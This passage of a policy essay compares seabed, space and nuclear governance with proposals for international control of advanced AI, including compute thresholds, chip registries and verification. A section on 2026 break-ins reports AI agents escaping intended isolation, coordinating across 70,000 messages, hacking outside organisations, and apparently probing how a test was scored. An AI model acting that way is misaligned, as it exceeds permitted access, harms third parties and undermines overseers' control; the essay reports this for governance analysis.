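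The Metals Company's American subsidiary was the first to apply. The area it applied for grew from about 25,000 square kilometres in 2025 to about 65,000 in 2026, according to Canadian Mining Journal's *TMC scores regulatory win in race to mine Pacific seafloor*. Officials will next decide only whether the application can go on to environmental review, according to PJ Media's *Trump Put Seabed Mining on the Fast Track* (2026), which draws on the company's filing to investors. News reports have made this step sound more final. Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026) refers to a decision on the licence and permit by mid-December. An American official has promised a first mining permit within twelve months, according to van Dyke's *NOAA Commits to First Deep-Sea Mining Certification Within Two Months*, a newsletter that favours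 mining.

The government is also leasing seabed off its own shores, where the Authority has no power because the area is under American jurisdiction. In November 2026 the government leased some 31 million acres off American Samoa.

The Metals Company also remains in the international system through its subsidiaries for Nauru and Tonga, which still hold contracts with the Authority. The Authority has been investigating whether the subsidiaries complied with those contracts. In July 2026 international judges ordered it to tell them what it was investigating and give them a fair chance to respond, according to the company's *TMC Welcomes Unanimous Decisions by International Tribunal* (2026). The company presents the orders as a victory, but they concern procedure and do not settle whether American permits are lawful. Eco-Business' *UN regulator delays deep-sea mining rules, extends disputed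 exploration deal* reported that the Authority's council extended a disputed exploration contract the same month. A company can therefore keep the Authority's protection while seeking permission from a government that rejects the Authority's control.

*ISA moves to challenge US, curb mining race*, in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reported that members planned to consider asking the judges for an opinion on mining by non-members. The newspaper warned that American licences could bring down the whole system. China has an interest because its companies and agencies hold more exploration contracts than any other country's. The request seems not to have passed. Apart from the budget, the environmental group WWF counted only one important decision at the meeting, which was to give mining companies provisional observer status.

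The Authority has no ships and cannot stop an American mining vessel. But its members have promised not to recognise anyone's title to minerals taken outside its rules, and this could matter commercially. PJ Media notes that The Metals Company says it may use existing processing plants overseas. If those plants are in member countries, their governments could refuse the cargo. It is unclear whether they would turn away cheap nickel and cobalt and quarrel with Washington over a principle.

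### The Moon Agreement

The Moon Agreement, which the General Assembly approved in 1979, also applied the common heritage principle to the Moon's natural resources. Its parties promised that when mining there was about to become feasible, they would set up an international system to manage it. They left the terms for later, so the agreement has no equivalent of the Enterprise or the two-site rule.

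Fewer than twenty countries have joined the Moon Agreement, and the United States, Russia and China are not among them. American space enthusiasts campaigned against it because they feared it would lead to the kind of system that Reagan later rejected for the seabed. In 2015 Congress gave Americans the right to own what they extract in space. The Artemis Accords, which the United States and seven other countries signed in 2020, state that taking resources is not in itself a claim to territory. More than fifty countries have signed them. Saudi Arabia signed in 2022 and left the Moon Agreement soon afterwards.

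The seabed convention attracted far more members than the Moon Agreement, probably in large part because it also settled fishing, shipping and coastal rights, which nearly every country needed whether or not it was interested in nodules. The Moon Agreement offered most governments little besides a promise to negotiate.

### Whether low stakes explain the successes

Supporters of joint ownership can cite CERN and Intelsat as proof that governments will put large sums and valuable machines under a body in which others can outvote them. CERN's members have done so for more than seventy years. The United States started with 61 per cent of the votes in Intelsat and accepted a cap on its share only seven years later, which counters the objection that a dominant country will never give up control.

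Sceptics reply that these bodies succeeded because little was at stake militarily, or because a leading country gained from them. The evidence mostly supports this. CERN's founders chose a field away from weapons, and Intelsat's members did not share rocket technology. The American armed forces had their own communications satellites from 1966 and did not depend on Intelsat. The United States gained a market for its satellite industry and some prestige in its competition with the Soviet Union.

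The sceptics' first explanation fits the seabed less well. Nodules have little direct military value, yet the United States stayed out, even after the other members had rewritten the terms largely to suit it. Low military stakes were not enough to bring it in when American companies expected to do better alone. The stakes can also rise after states sign an agreement, as they have in recent years because governments now regard nickel and cobalt as strategic materials and China refines much of the world's supply.

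Three cases are a small sample, and governments chose these fields partly because agreement looked possible, so the record cannot show what would have happened if they had tried the same terms with a weapon. CERN lost nothing when the Americans built a similar accelerator, and Intelsat survived private competitors for more than a decade. But the Atomic Development Authority proposed in 1946 could not have tolerated even one rival enrichment plant, because whoever owned it could have made a bomb.

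## How the argument was carried over to AI, and how far the nuclear comparison holds

The planners of 1946 could concentrate on mines and large plants because a bomb needs several kilograms of material that is hard to make. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom asked what would have happened if nuclear bombs had been easy to make. He imagines a world where anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Governments could not keep this secret for long, because other scientists would rediscover it, and they could not confiscate all the world's glass and batteries. Sooner or later somebody would destroy a city, and others would follow.

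Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which he attributes to luck rather than careful policy. Balls can't be put back, meaning that a technology can't be uninvented.

Part of the argument goes back at least to 1945, when Bertrand Russell told the House of Lords that it was "not enough to make war rare", as quoted in EA Forum's *Vulnerable world hypothesis*. Bostrom extended Russell's worry about governments to private individuals, which added a case for monitoring everyone.

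### The hypothesis

Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

1. States cannot police their territory well enough to stop every individual or small group from doing something that almost everyone condemns.
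2. States have no reliable way to solve common problems when their vital security is at stake.
3. People and governments have very varied motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual".

He defines devastation as the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's people, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He distinguishes four ways a world could be vulnerable.

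| Type | What goes wrong | Bostrom's example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | Bombs made from glass, metal and a battery |
| 2a | A few powerful actors have strong reasons to cause it | Nuclear forces so exposed that only the side that strikes first survives |
| 2b | A great many people each do a little damage for their own benefit | Global warming of 15 or 20°C instead of about 3°C |
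| 0 | A technology carries a hidden risk that nobody notices in time | A physics experiment that destroys the planet |

Bostrom mentions AI among the technologies that might create a type 2a vulnerability, but another of his examples fits AI developers more closely. In 1942 Edward Teller wondered whether an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and calculations showed that it would not. Bostrom supposes that they had shown a 1 per cent chance, and that ten more years of study would have settled the matter. The leaders of the Manhattan Project might still have gone ahead, for fear that Germany would. He counts this as type 2a rather than as an accident because the race would have given careful people a reason to take the risk. An AI company is in much the same position if it fears its next system but fears a careless rival more.

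### Watching everyone

Bostrom considers four remedies: restricting technology, changing people's motives, much better policing, and effective global governance. He thinks that ending all invention would itself be a catastrophe, but that governments can sensibly slow particular lines of research and speed up protective ones.

Changing motives would help less than one might expect. Suppose the world contains a million actors willing to cause a disaster, and the number needed to cause it is equally likely to fall in each tenfold range between 1 and 1 million. Halving the number of willing actors prevents the disaster only if it requires more than 500,000 of them. A factor of two covers about 0.30 of a tenfold range, and there are six ranges, so the chance of this is 0.30 ÷ 6, or 5 per cent. With three ranges it would be 10 per cent. Bostrom gives these two figures for the likely reduction in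 risk.

That leaves policing and governance. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would destroy a city whatever the punishment, which today means over 8,000 people. He describes a "High-tech Panopticon" meant to stop them all. Everyone would wear a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones, AI programs would classify what the wearer was doing, and officers would review anything suspicious and could send a drone or the police. If this cost $140 a person each year, it would take less than 1 per cent of the world's income.

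Policing alone would not protect against states, so Bostrom also wants an institution that can enforce agreements even when a government has strong reasons to cheat. It might order all nuclear weapons dismantled, with inspections as intrusive as necessary, or keep an arsenal of its own. A single dominant superpower could in theory do the same job. Some dangers would require both policing and international enforcement, since one country that refused to watch its citizens could become a base for an attack on everyone.

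He also doubts that governments can wait for the danger to appear, because negotiations take decades and a dangerous discovery might spread within days. Governments might therefore have to build the surveillance system beforehand and leave it mostly unused.

Bostrom concedes that surveillance could help despots suppress rebellion, and he shares the older fear of a world government that nobody could replace. He does not say whether the protection would be worth these risks, so he offers a reason for world authority without recommending it.

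Milan Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, objects that Bostrom's urn metaphor makes invention look random. New technologies grow out of existing ones, so researchers could map possible technologies and identify the dangerous ones before anyone develops them. This would give governments an option short of watching everybody, although a good map would also be useful to the people Bostrom fears.

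Ćirković also argues that totalitarian rule creates the kind of person it is supposed to guard against. He names the effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who invites aliens to invade Earth after Red Guards kill her father, but a fictional example cannot show how large the effect is. By Bostrom's arithmetic, surveillance that doubled the number of people willing to cause mass destruction would raise the risk by only 5 or 10 percentage points, and it would catch some of them.

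The panopticon is more awkward as protection against AI, because it relies on AI to watch eight billion people. A world that built it for this purpose would already have to trust AI with policing.

### How AI developers came to the atomic precedent

Two years after Bostrom's paper, Zaidi and Dafoe studied the atomic talks of 1944 to 1951 for lessons about AI. They chose this case because officials took the technology's power seriously from the start, had to make policy while its effects were uncertain, and were competing with a rival. They thought the next best comparison might be the campaign for international control of aviation.

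In May 2023 the leaders of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, wrote that "something like an IAEA" would probably be necessary for superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. Under their proposal, an international authority would oversee any project above a certain level of capability or computing power. Its powers would include inspecting systems, requiring audits and restricting how widely a company could release a system, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI's Altman Wants International Body Akin To Nuclear Watchdog IAEA*. Fortune (2023) reported that they also suggested a joint project, set up by the major governments, that existing efforts could join.

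OpenAI's proposal was closer to the licensing system of 1946 than to the IAEA, the agency it named, because the IAEA cannot forbid a country to enrich uranium.

*Governance of superintelligence*, by Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, also argued against trying to stop the technology. They wrote that stopping it would require "something like a global surveillance regime", and that even this might fail. Bostrom had suggested that the world might have to accept such surveillance, but OpenAI's leaders treated it as a reason to keep building, which their business also required.

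### Two tests for a dual-use technology

The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe have proposed two tests of whether governments can control a dual-use technology, and have applied them to 24 military technologies. The first is how easily an outsider can distinguish military from civil use. If the two look alike, an agreement needs closer inspection. The second is how deeply the technology is embedded in the armed forces and the economy. If it is used everywhere, inspectors will learn far more than whether the country is keeping its promise. Vaynman also developed, with Andrew Coe, the theory that inspection can expose a state to attack.

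| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to recognise** | Long-range missiles from about 1970: limits that satellites could check | Warships between the world wars: limits without inspectors |
| **Military use hard to recognise** | Nuclear energy: close inspection, which most states accept | Anti-satellite weapons after 1970: talks failed |

Missiles are the best evidence for the theory because they moved from one category to another. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on long-range missiles. The Soviet Union was launching satellites and testing missiles with the same rockets, often from the same sites, so the Americans asked to inspect both. The Soviets refused. By the early 1970s both countries kept their missiles in silos, while space rockets had become larger and flew from well-known bases. The Americans dropped their demand for inspections, and the two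 governments agreed on limits.

Nuclear energy does badly on the first test because civil and military plants look alike, but well on the second because they are separate from the rest of industry and the armed forces. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal nuclear know-how, but not that they would reveal the rest of the country's defences. Inspections can still identify the nuclear plants themselves as targets, as Iran complains.

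Limits on AI would be hard to verify for two reasons. The same model can write software for a bank or an army, and the difference may be visible only in its code and instructions. Armies and companies are also putting AI into almost everything they do, so an inspector who saw enough to detect cheating would see many other secrets too. Vaynman and Volpe expect agreements to limit AI itself to fail. They suggest regulating what states do with it instead, and accept that governments could then respond only after the damage was done. That is tolerable for a hacking attack, but much less so for an irreversible disaster.

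They are more confident about AI than their evidence about the worst category justifies. That category contains only five technologies, including motor vehicles, which few governments have ever wanted to limit. AI was not among the 24 technologies they studied, because they left out those that only support or improve a weapon.

The first test also matters only if civil use stays legal. A treaty could ban everyone from training AI systems above a certain size, much as the 1946 plan would have barred states from running dangerous plants. Inspectors would then only have to measure a system's size, without judging its purpose. Such a ban would not help with the second test, because the chips that train the largest models are also used in the rest of the economy.

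### Comparing the two technologies

Zaidi and Dafoe listed most of the following differences in 2021. Several look different five years later.

| Feature | Nuclear energy | AI | Effect on controlling AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce input | Uranium and large plants | Advanced chips from very few makers | Easier now, harder as methods improve |
| Developers | Governments | Mostly private companies | Harder |
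| Copying | Every bomb needs new material | A finished model is a file | Harder |
| Visible harm | Hiroshima and Nagasaki | Break-ins by AI agents | Harder, but less so since 2026 |
| Verification | Outsiders can detect tests and many plants | Outsiders can see data centres, but not what they compute | Harder |
| Value of having more | Falls once a country can retaliate | No known limit | Harder |
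| The technology's own behaviour | Accidents, which engineers understand fairly well | Systems may act against their makers' wishes | Harder for engineers, possibly easier for diplomats |

Chips are the closest equivalent to uranium because they are physical objects and only a few factories can make the most advanced ones. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites estimates that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's computing power in large AI clusters and China about 15 per cent. Chips are easier to control than plutonium in one respect, because a few stolen chips are of little use to anyone trying to match the leading AI companies, whereas a few kilograms of stolen plutonium are enough for a bomb. American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. At roughly $30,000 each, that is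 about 5,000 chips, while the largest AI data centres contain hundreds of thousands.

But chips are not radioactive, so inspectors would have more trouble finding a hidden store of them than one of nuclear material. Researchers also keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing, whereas physics fixes how much plutonium a bomb requires. The European Union's AI law presumes that a model is potentially dangerous if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. If better methods halved the requirement every year, a model equal to one at that threshold today would take only about 3 × 10²³ calculations to train in five years, far below the threshold.

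In 1946 the American government owned the bomb plants it offered to give up. A government that wanted to make the same offer for AI would have to take the technology from private companies or regulate them closely, and those companies have customers, investors and lobbyists. But governments already have courts and regulators to deal with companies, and they know much more about today's AI laboratories than the American government knew about Soviet physics in 1946.

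Some developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and no treaty can undo those downloads. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers weakened a model's safety training with ten examples, for less than $0.20. They used OpenAI's paid service, so keeping a model closed does not prevent this if customers are allowed to adjust it.

The time gained by restricting closed models depends on how far open models lag behind them. The research institute Epoch AI put the average lag at about three months in 2025. In September 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave the best closed model 58 points on its index, while the Chinese company Xiaomi claimed 46.3 for its leading open-weight model. These scores can't be converted into months, but they show that a real gap remains. Gomes argues that restrictions without a supervised alternative would drive users to smuggled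 chips and foreign providers, where nobody could watch them. That warning is reasonable for ordinary models but less persuasive for a model so dangerous that even a few months' delay matters.

**Verification.** The largest data centres use as much electricity as a city, so satellites can find them, but satellites cannot show whether they are training a new model or answering customers' questions. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) summarises a study by Mauricio Baker, who thinks inspectors could reduce the problem to one that arms control has solved before if they concentrated on chips and developed the methods early enough. Data centres may also become harder to spot, as the planners of 1946 warned that enrichment plants might.

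Extra nuclear weapons add little once a country can retaliate, which helped the superpowers agree on limits in the 1970s. Zaidi and Dafoe see no similar point at which further advances in AI would add little. A better system might help a country in every kind of competition at once, so a government that accepted a limit on AI could be giving up far more than one that accepted a limit on warheads.

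Unlike a bomb, an AI system might act against its owner, which makes it harder to build safely but could make an agreement easier. In the worked example of Coe and Vaynman's model, a secret weapon was worth 70 to the state that built it, and no agreement was possible. Suppose the weapon were an AI system with a 10 per cent chance of escaping control and causing its owner a loss of 200. It would then be worth 0.9 × 70 − 0.1 × 200, or 43, and the two states could agree. If the government believed the chance was 1 per cent, it would value the system at 67.3, and they could not. An agreement may therefore depend more on how dangerous each government believes AI to be than on how dangerous it is.

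### The break-ins of 2026

Zaidi and Dafoe wrote in 2021 that the accident risks of AI could seem subtle or fantastic, but they seem less so now. In July 2026 AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, broke into the company Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 had joined the attack. Anthropic, a rival company, disclosed in July that its models had breached three outside organisations in badly configured tests. Live Science's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* cites another case, in which an AI system hacked a government health website in Australia.

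The Hugging Face attack is good evidence that developers can fail to contain their own systems. It is weaker evidence that AI will try to seize power, since OpenAI had set the agents a hacking task and METR thought they were mainly trying to discover how the test was scored. The attack also did far less damage than an atomic bomb. Even the destruction of two cities was not enough to produce an agreement in 1946, so this attack is unlikely to produce one by itself.

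The break-ins changed what developers say and do. OpenAI paused some of its training in August and more in September. In an essay published on 12 September, "We Must Pace the Frontier", Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for outside evaluators inside the companies, coordination within the industry and co-operation between governments. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the pace needed controlling, though Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the whole industry did not have to slow down.

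The heads of AI companies can slow their own work immediately, whereas the people who understood the bomb in 1945 could only try to persuade the government that owned it. But each company has a reason to wait for the others, and a pause by two or three American companies would not bind anyone in China. A company in the lead may also gain from rules that hold back its competitors, so outsiders have reason to judge companies' calls for such rules by which of their own activities they stop.

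### Whether the comparison helps

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI. She argues that the comparison can be useful even where the two technologies differ, because it supplies ideas such as deterrence and stability, makes bold proposals easier to discuss, and helps people avoid designs that have already failed. One study she cites concludes from the Baruch Plan that rivals will not see a scheme as fair if it locks in one country's lead, a lesson that does not depend on the two technologies being alike.

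The American nuclear industry's response to the Three Mile Island accident may fit AI better than the Baruch Plan does. Live Science describes how power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in December 1979, nine months after the accident. Public support for nuclear energy had fallen from 69 per cent in 1977 to 46 per cent, and one company's accident had harmed every company. Although the companies did not trust one another, they agreed to share information and examine one another's safety. AI companies could do this without a treaty. But the power companies had a federal regulator that could close their plants, and AI companies have nothing comparable.

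Gibbons (2026) argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. They could do so by leading people to imagine a government that owns the laboratories and can stop work with an order. To stop work on AI, the American government would first have to win a fight with some of the richest companies in the world.

AI has improved in many steps, and people still disagree about which of them mattered. The nuclear analogy, however, suggests a single decisive moment, like the first atomic test in July 1945. A government that expects such a breakthrough in AI may race to be first, or put off making rules until it happens.

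The nuclear comparison is most often misread on secrecy. Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project despite its famous secrecy. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose study Hatz discusses, concludes that an AI project's main ideas would leak even under security as tight as at Los Alamos, so rivals would stay close behind. A developer that planned to build a powerful system in secret and then use its lead to make the system safe would have very little time. Zaidi and Dafoe add that secrecy also damaged American policy, because officials lacked the information to discuss it properly.

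Politicians now cite the nuclear comparison as a reason for hope. The American congressman Ro Khanna has called for an AI treaty with inspections, modelled on the agreements between Washington and Moscow. *The Nuclear Threat Is Roaring Back, Thanks to Donald Trump* (2026), a column reposted in the Rim Country Gazette, objects that this treats the nuclear danger as already solved. The objection is fair, since no treaty now limits American or Russian strategic weapons and inspectors cannot find Iran's enriched uranium. The Cold War agreements also came only after each side could destroy the other. If governments waited for the same balance in AI, at least two of them would already have the systems the treaty is supposed to prevent.

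## Proposals for an international body to inspect, license or forbid advanced AI

Current proposals would put controls in place before anyone has such a system. Under the mildest, the American and Chinese governments would agree on a few rules for their own armed forces. The strictest would forbid most large training runs, which produce new AI models, and track nearly every chip that could be used for one.

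| Proposal | What an international body would do | What a country that refused would face |
|---|---|---|
| US–China rules on military AI | No such body | Nothing automatic |
| Certification of national regulators | Check that each government supervises its own developers | Bans on its AI products and on chip sales to it |
| Inspecting agency with a chip agreement | Monitor national regulators and later audit data centres | No imports of the most advanced chips |
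| Plan A, a negotiated slowdown | Open research, with governments enforcing limits | The threatened destruction of its data centres |
| Prohibition of superintelligence | Track chips, monitor their use and enforce a low limit on training | Sanctions, then sabotage or attack |

### Rules without inspectors

Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai belong to a US–China dialogue that has met since 2019. In September 2026, Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* set out an American and a Chinese view of what the two countries might accept.

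The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* reports Sisson's argument that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or important infrastructure. Jiang wanted explicit red lines against an AI system deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems. He also asked for a shared definition of "meaningful human control", because the two governments could otherwise use the term for very different degrees of autonomy.

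Jiang also proposed a military hotline for AI incidents. If a defensive program in one country responded automatically to suspicious activity and the other country took the response for an attack, a call could explain that the action was accidental or that officials were still investigating. A hotline only works if someone answers, and Chinese officials refused American calls about a suspected spy balloon in February 2023. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University thinks nobody in the Chinese system will talk until the leadership has decided what to say, which can take days. That may be too slow, because two AI systems could escalate a cyber exchange in minutes.

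No outsider could check whether a country was following rules that require human approval for cyberattacks, since an attack looks the same with or without it. The rules may last anyway, because neither the United States nor China wants a machine to start a nuclear war on its behalf. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Neither government has publicly endorsed the newer proposals.

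Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* argues that even red lines go beyond what the next phase of official talks can deliver. It also rejects a proposal whose terms are lopsided, as the Baruch Plan's were. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, suggested that the talks aim for some constraints on China's AI development and "modest constraints" on American capabilities.

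Yang (2026), in *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile*, prefers disease control as a model. Members of the World Health Organization must report a potential international health emergency within 24 hours of assessing it, but they keep their laboratories. A similar duty for AI would cover incidents like the break-ins of July 2026. But it would depend on governments to report incidents that embarrass them, and China concealed the SARS outbreak for months in 2002 and 2003.

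### Certifying countries

Under a more demanding approach, an international body would check national regulators. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify whole jurisdictions, meaning countries or other territories with their own laws. Governments would license and inspect their own companies, and the organisation would check that the governments' rules met international standards. *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a summary of the plan by three of its designers, argues that national rules will not be enough without this kind of international coordination.

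Certified countries would penalise uncertified ones by banning imports of goods whose supply chains included AI from those countries, and could also refuse to sell them specialised chips. The organisation could make both bans a condition of certification, so any country that wanted to trade with members would have to help isolate non-members. The pressure to join would therefore increase as more countries did.

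Aviation already works partly this way. ICAO, the technical body that came out of the Chicago conference of 1944, audits how well governments supervise their airlines, and countries can restrict flights from places that don't meet its standards. The United States downgraded Mexico's aviation safety rating in May 2021, and Mexican airlines could not add American routes until September 2023, after Mexico changed its aviation law.

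Certification would avoid two of the problems that caused the atomic talks to fail. Each importing country would impose its own penalties, so a Security Council veto could not block them. Foreign inspectors would examine laws, budgets and enforcement records, so they would have little need to enter a laboratory.

Even a competent regulator can approve a dangerous product. American aviation regulators had an excellent reputation when they approved the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people. Trager and colleagues also limit their plan to civilian AI, so a government could train the same model under its defence ministry.

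The trade penalty would also be hard to apply. A customs officer can't tell whether a clothing factory used an uncertified AI system to design a shirt or schedule its production. Once most factories use AI for something, the ban would cover nearly everything a country sells. Importers could impose such an embargo on a small country, but China exports more goods than any other country. Refusing certification to the United States would cut members off from many of the best AI systems.

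### An agency and a chip agreement

People who call for an "IAEA for AI" usually want an agency with its own inspectors. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, several of whom worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI, describe an Advanced AI Governance Organization that would set safety standards, help governments apply them and possibly check compliance. They thought monitoring across major geopolitical divides would be "highly difficult", though they hoped rival powers might share an interest in safety.

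Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests how governments could build up to such an agency. They would first require domestic developers to give notice of their largest training runs. Later, developers might have to submit a safety case, a structured argument that the run was acceptably safe, as operators of nuclear power stations do. Eventually, they might need permission to start a run and separate permission to release the finished model.

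An International AI Agency would harmonise and monitor these national systems. It would grow out of joint testing by the government institutes that already evaluate AI models, and only later try inspecting data centres. Like the IAEA, it would also have to spread the benefits of the technology it policed.

Belfield would support the agency with a Secure Chips Agreement, his equivalent of the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty. A country could import the most advanced chips only if the agency had certified its regulation. The agreement would offer its members computing power, as the treaty offered its members help with nuclear power. A country that broke the rules would keep the chips it already had, but they would fall behind newer ones within a few years.

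That offer of advanced chips should appeal to countries that can't make their own, but it gives outsiders much less influence over China. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands already restrict what China can buy, so China has less to lose by refusing, and the restrictions have given it a strong reason to develop its own chip industry. To reward China with chips, Washington would have to offer ones it now withholds for military reasons, and that offer will become less attractive as Chinese chips improve.

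Belfield argued in September 2024 that governments had already taken the first steps and could continue gradually. One of those steps was an American executive order that required developers to report training runs of more than 10²⁶ calculations. Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025. A gradual process is easier to start than the Baruch Plan was, but each government can reverse its steps without breaking a treaty.

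### From the chip factory to the training run

Nearly all the stronger proposals rely on controlling compute, the processing power used to train and run AI. Developers also need data and methods, but anyone can copy those. Belfield points out that the supply chain for chips is even more concentrated than the nuclear one. Many steps in making AI chips have only one to three manufacturers, while each dual-use item on the list kept by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting countries, has between 6 and 59.

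Focusing on compute also lets regulators act before a model is trained. Developers often discover what a model can do only after training it, when a thief could already copy it. But they can estimate the amount of computing beforehand from the number of chips and how long the chips will run.

Consider a training run of 10²⁵ operations, on chips that each deliver 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. This is roughly what Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can manage. The run takes

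10²⁵ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹⁰ chip-seconds

or about 290,000 chip-days. A developer could use 10,000 chips for 29 days.

The planners of 1946 wanted to follow uranium from the mine to the laboratory. A full system for AI would follow chips in much the same way:

1. Factory. The manufacturer gives each advanced chip a unique number and enters it in a registry.
2. Sale. Buyers and sellers report every transfer, and inspectors ask to see chips that they have picked at random from the registry.
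3. Data centre. Owners register large sites and report how they are using the chips.
4. Training run. The developer declares the run in advance, and inspectors check that the chips did what it declared.
5. Release. Independent testers examine the model before customers can use it.

Random checks need few inspectors. Suppose the registry lists 10 million chips and a government has secretly moved 10,000 of them, or one in a thousand, to a hidden site. If inspectors ask to see 3,000 chips, the chance that at least one is missing is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent. The owners would have to produce each chip too quickly to bring it back from another site. They would also have to hand in broken chips, because otherwise a smuggler could report that the missing ones had failed.

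Inspectors would find it harder to establish what the registered chips were doing. A data centre with 100,000 chips supplies 36.5 million chip-days a year, and the training run above uses less than 1 per cent of that. An accounting error of 1 per cent could therefore hide the whole run. Inspectors have the same problem with plutonium at Rokkasho.

The computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed some ways around this in 2023. In one, which Belfield describes, an auditor sends cryptographic challenges to random chips. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns nothing about the content of the chip's work. Shavit also suggested saving occasional snapshots of a model during training. Inspectors could repeat the short stretch of training between two snapshots to check whether the declared data and method produced the same result.

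Those snapshots are among the most valuable secrets a company has. According to Belfield, no AI company in 2024 had security good enough to reliably stop criminal gangs, let alone foreign intelligence services. An agency that collected snapshots from every developer would be a major target for spies. It could reduce this danger by running the test inside the data centre, on equipment that both governments had examined, and releasing only a yes-or-no result. The missile-factory sensor in the 1987 treaty worked on the same principle.

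In November 2026, twelve Chinese and Western researchers drew on past cooperation to explore what the US and China could check and the limits of those checks (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*). Their collaboration shows that specialists on both sides are willing to discuss verification, though they do not speak for their governments.

Military secrets may be harder to protect than commercial ones. A registry of large data centres would also be a list of targets, an objection Iran has raised to nuclear inspections. Governments could exempt military data centres, but one exempt site with 10,000 chips would be enough for the training run in the example. They could also limit inspections to chips bought after the agreement began, which would expose less but leave older chips uninspected.

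### How a fixed threshold goes out of date

A government that wanted to avoid the registry could build its own site with smuggled or domestically made chips. If each chip and its cooling use 1.4 kilowatts, 10,000 chips would use about 14 megawatts, as much as 12,000 American homes. Intelligence services have a reasonable chance of noticing that, although many ordinary factories use as much power.

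The site needed to train a model of a given capability shrinks as training methods improve. If researchers make training three times more efficient each year, the same capability takes a ninth of the computing after two years. The figures in the table are for the same chips and a 29-day training run.

| Years from now | Operations needed | Chips needed | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁵ | 10,000 | 14 megawatts |
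| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 1,111 | 1.6 megawatts |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²³ | 123 | 0.17 megawatts |

After four years the equipment would fit in a large room, and better chips would shrink it further. The threefold assumption is not extreme, since Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computing cost of reaching a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years.

A legal threshold of 10²⁵ operations would almost immediately stop covering a model that now needs slightly more than that, and even one that needs 10²⁷ today would fall below it in a little over four years.

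The largest training runs keep growing. OpenAI trained GPT-4, released in 2023, with about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, and Belfield cites a projection that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ is possible by 2030. He expects governments to raise their compute thresholds so that the rules still cover only the few most advanced developers. Raising them makes sense if the aim is to examine new abilities. But a government that wants to keep a known dangerous ability out of general reach has to lower its threshold every year, which extends the rules to more and smaller developers.

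Governments could partly solve this by requiring registration above a low threshold, which they would reduce over time, and a licence above a higher one. They could also base licences on tests of what a model can do, but they would then be acting after the model had been trained.

Limits on training also don't cover what developers do with a finished model. They can get better results by letting it work longer on each problem or by running many copies together. For example, a cap on the size of future training runs would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. An agency concerned with such incidents would also have to monitor how data centres run models, which means looking at ordinary customers' use of AI.

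### Plan A

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a research group, proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040. In *AI 2040*, Larsen, Dean and colleagues (2026) expect companies to build AI smarter than humans within one to ten years if nobody stops them. They fear that this would end in human extinction or in rule by whoever controlled the systems. Under their proposal, called Plan A, the United States and China agree in 2029 to stop racing.

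Plan A relies on complete openness about AI research. Companies would publish their methods, so that dozens of firms in several countries could catch up with the leaders and governments could see what each firm was doing. The firms would then advance together, under limits that governments enforced. Niels Bohr made a similar argument about atomic energy in 1944.

Openness removes one reason to race, because a company that must publish its discoveries can't keep a secret lead. But it also helps cheats, because a covert project could use everyone else's methods while keeping its own discoveries secret. Even a small store of hidden chips would therefore become more useful every year, so Plan A would need very good chip tracking, even though it requires less secrecy than any other proposal.

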